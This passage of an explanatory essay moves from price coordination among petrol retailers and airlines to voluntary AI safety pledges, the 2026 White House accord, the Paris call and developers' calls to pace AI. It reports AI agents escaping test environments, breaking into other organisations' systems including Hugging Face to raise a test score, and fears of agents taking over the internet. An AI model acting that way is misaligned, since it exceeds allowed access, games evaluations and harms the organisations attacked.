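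Perth's average margin rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were also rising elsewhere in Australia, so that comparison exaggerates the effect of coordination. Relative to other Australian cities, Perth's margin rose by 1.00 to 3.49 cents, or 19% to 64%, depending on the years and weeks included. Byrne and de Roos therefore have stronger evidence of how the firms coordinated than of how much the coordination cost drivers.

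### What airline executives told investors

Petrol retailers can see one another's prices exactly, but an airline sees only its rivals' listed fares, not what passengers actually paid. Demand also varies with the weather and local events, and connecting passengers make it difficult to tell how well a route is doing. Recent theory by Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna suggests that cheap talk may be especially useful in such markets. Firms can check their rivals' messages against one another and against their own results, which can support collusion that would otherwise fail.

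Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, looked for this kind of coordination in earnings calls, where executives discuss quarterly results with analysts. They searched 520 transcripts from 11 US airlines, dated 2002 to 2016, for talk of "capacity discipline", the industry's phrase for limiting the number of seats. When executives used other words, the three researchers read the transcripts and counted only those they all considered relevant. The idea came up in 41% of the calls by the older "legacy" airlines, such as American, Delta and United, but in far fewer of the low-cost airlines' calls.

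Some executives said more than the phrase. In 2008, an Alaska Airlines executive said that high fuel prices required every airline to make a proportionate cut in any given market. The executive said Alaska would start cutting, see what its competitors did, and reverse the cuts if it was losing ground. This statement has the same form as the offers from Valassis and KPN.

The researchers then compared the number of seats airlines offered on individual routes. Suppose Delta and United both talk about capacity discipline, but US Airways doesn't. Delta's remarks apply to its whole network, so if Delta only wants to tell investors about weak demand, it should cut seats on routes it shares with either airline. If it is coordinating, it should cut mainly on routes it shares with United. The statistical model also accounted for permanent differences between routes, changes affecting a whole airline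 in a given quarter, and trends at each airport.

| Which legacy airlines talked about capacity discipline | Change in an airline's seats on the route |
|---|---|
| All of those on the route, if there were at least two | −2.0% |
| Only the airline itself | +1.7% |
| All but one | −0.2% (could be zero) |
| All the airline's legacy rivals, but not the airline itself | −0.1% (could be zero) |
| An airline that had the route to itself | +0.3% to +2.6% |

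The airlines cut seats on a route only when all the legacy airlines serving it had talked publicly. They didn't cut seats after talking alone, or on routes where they had no competitors, as they should have if they were only informing investors. A silent airline also didn't cut seats after hearing its rivals, as it should have if the airlines were learning about demand from one another.

The 2% effect isn't trivial, given that the average change in seats was 3.67% on comparable routes where the airlines could have coordinated in this way but didn't. In a stricter version of the model, which treated each combination of competitors on a route separately, the effect was 1.5%. Average fares rose by about 0.6%, but this estimate is imprecise and most of the increase came from low-cost airlines.

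One of the checks is less reassuring than Aryal and colleagues suggest. What airlines say later shouldn't affect the number of seats they offer today, but when added to the model, it predicted 0.7% more seats, a statistically significant result. This effect is small and in the opposite direction from the main effect, so it probably doesn't account for the main effect, but it suggests that the model misses something about when airlines choose to talk. The model could also miss a fall in demand that happened to affect the routes shared by the airlines that talked.

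### Other reasons for prices to move together

Rivals may raise prices at the same time because their costs have gone up. The firm that announces first may just have noticed the change first. Duquesne and Brosse point out in *Pro-competitive rationale of public price announcements* that suppliers and customers can then use its announcement as a barometer of changing conditions. This could have happened in Perth, where BP owned the only nearby refinery and may have known more about costs than its rivals. But Byrne and de Roos found that wholesale costs and economic shocks didn't predict when BP ran its experiments. Costs would also hardly explain why every chain settled on Thursdays, or on cuts of exactly 2 cents.

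The firms may also have talked in private. In the 1990s the main vitamin manufacturers published their price increases in trade journals while running international cartels, which they later admitted. Marshall et al. (2008) found that these announcements were very different from those before 1985, so researchers can sometimes tell from announcements whether firms are also colluding in private. Byrne and de Roos can't rule out telephone calls between the petrol companies. But if the companies had agreed on Thursdays by telephone, Woolworths and Coles would probably not have been caught unprepared when BP skipped its second Wednesday.

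Firms may also use public communication as a substitute for private communication. Thomas Bourveau and co-authors found in 2020 that when governments pursued cartels more effectively, firms' earnings calls contained more information that could help rivals coordinate.

### What the successful cases have in common

The successful cases all involved markets with few major firms. The tariff case had eight airlines, but many routes had only two or three. In Perth, four chains ran about two-thirds of the stations. Gull, an independent firm, took longer than the chains to adopt the 2-cent rule, perhaps because a cheap, unbranded seller has more to gain from undercutting.

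One firm also had to be willing to raise its price first. BP accepted looking more expensive than its rivals for four months, and later led price increases with a dozen stations. Holding a higher price isn't enough on its own, since Valassis did so for about eight months and News America never followed. AirTran and Delta avoided most of the cost of going first because AirTran had said in advance that it would probably match Delta.

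The firms coordinated on simple terms that their rivals could check, such as a $15 bag fee or a Thursday price increase. U-Haul's prices were harder to check because they depended on where each truck started and finished. Its chief executive could tell competitors that U-Haul was leading, but he complained that they had a hard time seeing what the company was doing.

Quick feedback also helped firms coordinate, as expected from the ferry example, although it can give them more to fight over. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol retailers who could respond to one another in almost real time. They went through three years of price wars and experiments before they settled on a stable system of price signals that raised their profits. In Perth, a rule meant to help drivers let retailers change prices only once a day, so they couldn't dispute who should move first within the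 day. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Byrne thinks this is why Perth settled much faster than Melbourne, where the dispute lasted almost five years.

### How coordination breaks down, and how leaders repair it

The clearest sign that coordination is failing is a leader whose price stays above its rivals' after they have had time to respond. Valassis was in this position in 2001, and so was BP from August to November 2009. Another sign is that firms start to raise prices at different times. In Perth, price jumps had spread across different days of the week before the cycle became unstable.

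After BP stopped leading in August 2012, the chains' Thursday prices began to differ by a cent or two. An outsider can easily mistake ordinary errors like these for a breakdown in coordination. A station that had priced 2 cents too high on Thursday usually cut by 4 cents on Friday instead of 2, which brought it back into line. The firms no longer needed a leader to correct such mistakes, and their Thursday margins rose from about 16 cents to 19 cents by January 2015.

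When coordination fails, a short punishment can be enough. The ferry companies planned to punish undercutting forever, but if δ is 0.9 and they notice undercutting by the next month, two months of low fares make it unprofitable. A short price war also costs the firms less than a long one if it began with a misunderstanding. American's cheap fares to Atlanta were a brief punishment with a clear reason attached, and American withdrew them as soon as Delta gave way.

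BP restored coordination differently in March 2010, without punishing any of its rivals. It had tried persisting alone and then following its rivals to Fridays, but neither had worked. It succeeded by demonstrating for one week what it wanted the others to do, on a day when they could all see it, and then leading again until they could coordinate without a leader.

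## Governments' voluntary commitments for AI developers

Outsiders cannot easily see how well an AI company controls its models, unlike BP's prices, which rivals could read on a sign. A government that asks for better controls may therefore not know whether it got them. Even so, governments have relied heavily on voluntary pledges to influence AI developers since 2023. Assessing each pledge requires knowing what the government asked for, what the companies were already doing, what they changed, and who checked.

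A company that already hires outsiders to test its models gives up nothing by promising to do so, and a government that obtains the promise can announce a success even though no one has done anything new.

### The White House pledges of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to test their own models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (*red-teaming*), to share information about risks, and to help people recognise AI-generated images and sound. They also promised to protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The White House did not set up a system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

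*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scores each company on evidence it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every item. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%. The companies did best on marking AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, but half of them made no models that generate images or sound and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that made such models averaged 84%.

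The sixteen companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 67%.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company could protect its model weights well and still score zero. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of security measures would help attackers. Other scores may be too generous. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

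The larger difficulty is that the scores don't show what the companies would have done without the pledges. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which any seller has reason to do. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the pledges better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored much higher than the rest (74% against 41%). The forum may have helped its members comply, or it may have attracted companies that were already doing what the pledges asked.

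The wording made compliance harder to judge. For example, companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without agreeing what an empowered team could do. In July the pledges covered only models more powerful than any then released. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signing company's own most powerful model, so it differed between companies.

### A deadline set in Seoul

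At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments obtained a more specific promise from sixteen developers. TVC News lists OpenAI, Google and Meta among them, along with companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks, what level of risk it considered intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below its limit. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

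This time anyone could check at least part of the promise by looking for a framework on each company's website by the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, when about twenty had signed the commitments. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (whose version was a draft) published theirs in the first ten days of February. That timing is better evidence of a change in behaviour than the scores on the 2023 pledges, since it is hard to see why all four would otherwise have picked the same ten days.

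Publishing a framework is much easier than stopping work on a profitable model because of it. Each company also chose its own limits, so two companies could keep their promises while accepting very different risks. Governments and companies had agreed that the Paris summit would define common "red lines", but it didn't. Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, complaining that it lacked practical clarity, and Anthropic called the event a missed opportunity.

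Later frameworks are weaker evidence of the Seoul pledge's effect, because a California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish them. Independent ratings are also inconclusive. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, gave no developer an overall grade above C+. Its criteria went well beyond what the companies had promised, so a company could keep every pledge and still get a poor grade.

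### The accord of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, several companies admitted that their AI *agents* (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. On 29 September President Trump signed a one-page document with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The White House called it the Accord on Super Intelligence. The document's own title was "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes it at length. It describes "four layers of controls and audits" for each company:

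1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
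4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the four steps into law over time might make sense. They accepted no penalties and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method.

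In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies for security risks, criticizes the pact's wording. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The pact's signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" have the four layers, a statement nobody can show is false, and they use "will" only for their promise to hold meetings. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the document ends with a statement that each company is "committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A court couldn't enforce that statement, but a reporter could ask a company about it.

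The text also requires less than some accounts suggest. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports that the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, with the power to raise the alarm. None of the four layers requires this, and a company could satisfy the third with an auditor who came in once a year.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". At the same event, he signed an executive order that did bind federal agencies, requiring them to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

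### Dates for some of the promises

On 3 December officials met the six companies again and set dates. CNA and Reuters both quote the White House statement, which describes the promises with noticeably different degrees of firmness:

| Date | What the companies would do | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed" |
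| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

The first deadline fell 28 days after the meeting, and most of that time was in December. A company starting from nothing would struggle to find an auditor and build a team that quickly, so the timetable seems to suit companies that already had most of what they were promising.

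Critics' main complaint since September has been that the companies were already doing what they committed to. AI Central, an opinion blog, argues that all six already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, and that some had just spent a month publicly asking for much more, including binding federal rules. Sanger, who is less hostile, also writes that many of the executives were already taking the steps they signed up to.

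"All six" may be too strong. Five of the six had signed the 2023 pledges (xAI had not), and Wang and colleagues scored them between 50% (Nvidia) and 83% (OpenAI), with Meta at 67%. Of the five, only Google had public evidence of empowering its trust and safety teams, the item most like the accord's second layer. The scores were nearly two years old by the time of the accord, and they measured disclosure. Still, they suggest that the companies had different starting points.

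A company can also have controls that don't work. The companies had warning systems before the summer of 2026, and by their own accounts those systems failed. An outside auditor who tested them beforehand might have found the weaknesses before the agents did. An honest audit could therefore lead to changes even at a company that already has every team and committee on the list, but it would have to be better than the audits the company was getting before.

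The argument for setting dates is that outsiders can then tell whether a company is late. Until December, any signatory could say it was working on the accord, and nobody could contradict it. After 31 December, an outsider can ask all six companies who their auditor is, when the contract began, and what the auditor can see. If five answer and one refuses, the refusal is informative. The contract date is especially useful because it shows whether the company hired a new auditor or renamed an existing arrangement.

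Dates would help most if the companies are in something like an assurance game, in which each would pay for serious auditing as long as its rivals did too. Each could then check on its rivals at a known time instead of guessing. But this works only if the relevant information is public. Of the December promises, only the process for internal controls clearly has to be announced. A company could hire an auditor and convene its board committee without publishing what either found.

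It is also unclear what the auditors will measure. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, and "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate minimum that each sets for itself. If each sets its own, the companies would be no easier to compare than they were under their Seoul frameworks. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part of it. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027.

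### The Paris call

France had organised a separate pledge between the signing of the accord and the December meeting. On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral.

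The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with shared technical standards. The companies also agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings, and shut systems down when something goes badly wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Libnanews (2026) adds that the evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions.

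The directory is potentially the most useful part because outsiders could use it to compare companies without asking each one. The American companies have deadlines but little duty to publish, and the companies in Paris agreed to publish without deadlines, so a developer could probably look cooperative while doing little under either arrangement. That would be harder if it had to put its results in the directory by 31 January.

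Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. The call also lacks important signatories. Google and Meta had signed in Washington but did not sign in Paris, and neither the United States nor China signed, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussion. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both documents. Shutdown mechanisms or outside testing could slow them down, while two of their main competitors made no similar promise in Paris. The call remains open, so Google and Meta could still join.

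Some of the governments involved had already asked for more than voluntary commitments. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Netherlands published that call and signed the voluntary call in Paris seven weeks later. The Paris text refers approvingly to the September call and says participants agreed that a clear regulatory framework is needed. This gives developers some reason to think that the voluntary stage is temporary, at least in Europe.

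### A sender who contradicts himself

Developers in the United States have had a harder time working out what their government wants. In May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering a working group that could oversee the testing of powerful models before release (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). By the end of September it had settled for self-regulation, according to Duball's reading of the accord in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump rejected calls to slow down, and his administration argued that regulation would help China get ahead. In the week before he signed the accord, Trump still called reports of misbehaving AI agents a "HOAX" that his opponents were exploiting.

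How much this should weaken the accord depends on why a company would comply. Suppose ignoring the accord would save a company $4 million, but would lose it $10 million if the president is serious about the accord, because he would then support a strict law or give the company's government contracts to a rival. The company should comply if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that he is serious. Suppose its estimate starts at 50% and changes as follows, using invented percentages.

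| What the president or his officials do | Chance if he is serious | Chance if he isn't | Company's new estimate that he is serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| He calls the incidents a hoax | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| He signs the accord | 90% | 60% | 23% |
| Officials meet the companies and set dates | 80% | 30% | 44% |

The signature barely raises the company's estimate that the president is serious, because a president who didn't care might well sign too. Signing requires nothing of him, and voters worried about AI may like it. The hoax remark changes the estimate more, in the other direction, because a serious president would seldom make it. On these numbers, the company ignores the accord in September and complies after the December meeting, when officials had at least spent some time on it and created something to follow up. If the president had never made the remark, the estimate would have been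 60% after the signing and 80% after the meeting.

A sender who contradicts himself may be trying to please two audiences. Before the midterm elections, Trump had reason to tell anxious voters that the companies were under control, and to tell investors that nobody would hold the companies back. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied this kind of cheap talk in 1989. They found that speaking to both audiences at once can keep a sender honest, but can also destroy the credibility he would have had with one of them in private. The second result seems closer to what happened here, though it's hard to be sure without knowing what Trump told the executives over lunch.

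The contradiction matters less if the accord is working as a focal point, a standard each company uses because it expects the others to. Six companies that want a common standard can use the four layers even if they all think the president has lost interest. He also hasn't proposed a rival standard, such as a list of three layers, which would disrupt coordination more than the contradiction does.

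His remarks probably don't change what the companies believe about the danger, since they know far more about their own incidents than he does. But his remarks could change what customers and voters believe. A customer who thinks the incidents were a hoax is less likely to ask for an auditor's report, which gives the company less reason to commission a good one.

### Where a law may be doing the work

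The companies may also be responding to Congress or a regulator rather than the president. Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first week of June 2026, when the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, and two House members, one from each party, were circulating a draft of a Great American AI Act. Congress was still considering legislation in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish its framework for frontier AI. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that state and federal drafts also include internal controls and outside auditors, two of the accord's main elements.

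A company that expects a law to make its voluntary commitments mandatory has little to lose by complying early. If the promised controls cost $10 million a year and a law will require them from next year, starting now costs the company an extra $10 million, whereas ten years of voluntary compliance with no law would cost $100 million. A company might also comply to persuade legislators that they don't need a law. In that case it would do whatever is most visible, and would have much less reason to continue once the bill had failed.

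AI Central suspects a third motive, which is to gain an advantage over smaller developers. The largest developers already have the staff and committees that the four layers require, but smaller ones would have to add them. If Congress turns the accord into law, the signatories will already meet the rules, which they wrote themselves, and their competitors won't. The blog reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has made a similar accusation about the companies' safety campaign. The motive is plausible, though a company that sincerely wanted safety rules would also propose ones it knew how to follow.

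Ferguson's agency is itself a possible backstop. The day after the signing, it said it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over how they contain their AI agents and what they disclose about them. The commission can already sue a company whose public statements deceive customers, so a developer that announces an external audit and then doesn't arrange one would be taking some legal risk, even though the accord itself has no penalty. That risk also gives cautious developers a reason to keep their announcements vague.

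All of these explanations predict that the companies will hire auditors, so the hiring alone won't show which is right. What the companies do if the bill fails or the investigation closes would be better evidence. The 2023 pledges offer an imperfect version of that test. The Biden administration followed them with an executive order. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges, told Sanger that it did so because officials knew voluntary promises wouldn't be enough. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 but left the pledges in place. Wang and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence twenty days earlier. If someone scored the same companies on the same 30 items again, lower scores would suggest that they had been complying partly because of the order. Steady scores would be harder to interpret because California has since passed its own law.

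## AI developers' public calls to slow down

Governments have mostly asked AI companies for tests, audits and reports. In 2026 the heads of several companies called for *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety work can keep up. This is a bigger sacrifice than giving up some privacy to an auditor, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Researchers had been modelling the choice of whether to slow down for about a decade, and their models suggest when a public call might change it.

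### What models of AI races predict

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and being more careful slows it down. The winner's level of care, *s*, is a number from 0 to 1 that equals the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

In a race between two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by Δ, on a scale where a team gains 1 by dropping all its precautions. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if its rival wins safely. Enmity, *e*, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

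1. If the leader wins with care *s*, the follower can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
2. The follower can win instead by lowering its own care to just under *s* − Δ. It can then expect about *s* − Δ.
3. It has no reason to do this as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its care, *s*, at its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), or at 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, *s* is 0.5, so disaster and a safe outcome are equally likely. Halving the lead would cut the chance of a safe outcome to 25%, while halving the enmity would raise it to 100%.

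Both teams would prefer a deal in which each takes every precaution, because it would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.4. But a follower that trusted the leader to keep the deal could get nearly 0.7 by breaking it. Promises achieve nothing here because the winner takes everything, each team chooses its level of care only once, and neither team can check on the other. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities.

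Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni were more hopeful in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2022). They modelled groups whose members tend to copy whoever is doing well, and who face a common risk if too few of them cooperate. Cooperation did best in small groups, when members had to give up little and thought failure very likely to hurt them. The reasoning resembles that in the example of the ten firms and their security test. Suppose each company would lose half of what it has, on average, if cooperation failed. A company that must give up 2% of what it has to cooperate should do so if it sees at least a 4% chance that its own choice decides the outcome, but if it must give up 30%, that chance has to be at least 60%. Companies might therefore all accept inspectors, which is a small sacrifice, but not slow down, which is a much larger one, even if their fear of failure is the same.

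The Anh Han and colleagues studied pledges directly in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). In their model, developers choose whether to pledge to act safely, and those that break the pledge face a sanction. This gave good results in every version of a short race that they examined, whereas punishing all risk-taking sometimes did harm. The arrangement requires someone who can detect and punish broken pledges.

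### Policies that spread, and a promise that didn't last

AI companies have copied one another's safety measures before. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied further development to safeguards against specific dangers. Anthropic describes it as the first policy of its kind. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, days before governments met the companies in Seoul, so neither waited for the deadline agreed there.

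The policies were often vague. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended the vagueness by comparing the policies to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. He thought critics should pay less attention to the lack of rigour and more to how often companies revised their policies and whether they settled the open questions.

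But a company can also weaken its policy. In a policy that spread through the industry, Anthropic had originally committed itself to pausing if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that promise, the most demanding in the policy, in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Armstrong and his co-authors would predict, since in their model a company can take only as much care as its lead allows.

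### From the July letter to the September essay

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he also said developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to prepare.

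By the end of the month, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that no company or country could slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for a joint slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), those tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains that the signatories did not ask for a pause.

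This is a sensible request from people in an assurance game, who would slow down if they could be sure the others would too. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had already outlined one way to do it. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and notify the others, who would pause related work too. OpenAI's pause in July resembled the first half of that scheme, but nobody had arranged for other developers to pause in response.

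On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive made his own appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face attack, but were more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had, but he now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

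His plan had three steps. First, each company would admit *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He said that parts of the second step, the slowdown itself, would need government support for legal reasons.

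Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators as well. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft soon welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. According to the same article, Altman wrote that pacing meant accepting slower progress than was possible, and that companies did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules to start.

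The agreement was unusual among bitter rivals, but, as with Artemis's promise to hunt stag, outsiders could learn little from it about what any of them would do. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier AI improved each year, but three years later they had agreed on no such limit.

### Whether the evaluators are in place

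The promise of evaluators was specific enough to check. By 15 October, about a month after the essay, six employees of the testing nonprofit METR had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto METR's findings, and METR could publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

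Anthropic gave its other evaluators much less. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. Mowshowitz describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six would spend four months investigating whether models might covertly work against the company, and would publish two reports. OpenAI could ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but could not ask for redactions because a finding was unfavourable. Apollo could not publish what it learned from talking to employees unless it confirmed the information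 independently or OpenAI formally vouched for it. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, nobody had given a starting date when the agreement became public.

Critics objected that employees have much more freedom than the assessors did. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff. None could read staff's internal messages. Apollo's team could talk freely only with people OpenAI had approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

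OpenAI has therefore done something it was not doing in August, but it has not yet kept Altman's promise as he worded it. The company presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention his pledge. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry and welcomed the agreements, worried that OpenAI was quietly replacing Altman's promise with the weaker commitments in the accord.

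### A limit in search of a number

Developers who agree to pace themselves still need to define how fast is too fast. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Under his proposal, they would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they had better ways to monitor what their models were doing.

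A model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A lower score means better predictions. The last column below assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test | Typical probability given to the right token |
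|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The OpenAI model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

A model's abilities can change a lot when its score falls only slightly, and Pachocki stressed that nobody had known beforehand which abilities would appear where. This is his reason for having a limit, but it also makes a safe limit hard to choose.

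Mint's *Explained* sets out several weaknesses that he listed himself. Companies test on different data, and the score does not correspond to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and as models approach it, ever smaller improvements will represent ever larger gains in ability.

Comparing companies is harder still because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with the values of −ln(*p*) adding up to 200 for each. The model scores 0.8 if its company's software cuts the passage into 250 tokens, but 1.0 if the software cuts it into 200. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, though not the difference in test data.

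The most serious weakness is that the score measures only *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training can teach a model to reason at length, which makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI until the end of 2025.

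Publishing the scores was still a concession. Pachocki acknowledged that it showed competitors where OpenAI stood, which a company in a race would normally hide. In Armstrong's model such information makes the race more dangerous, but developers can't enforce a common limit without it. Microsoft soon followed, using OpenAI's test data with permission. Its MAI-2 model scored 0.819, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's scores because both companies divide text into tokens the same way. Anthropic had published no score by early December. Mowshowitz thought US securities law might be the reason, since the company had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December.

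So far, Pachocki has asked the industry to agree on a unit of measurement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no first limit and no date.

### The statements of 30 November

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would also limit the pace of development.

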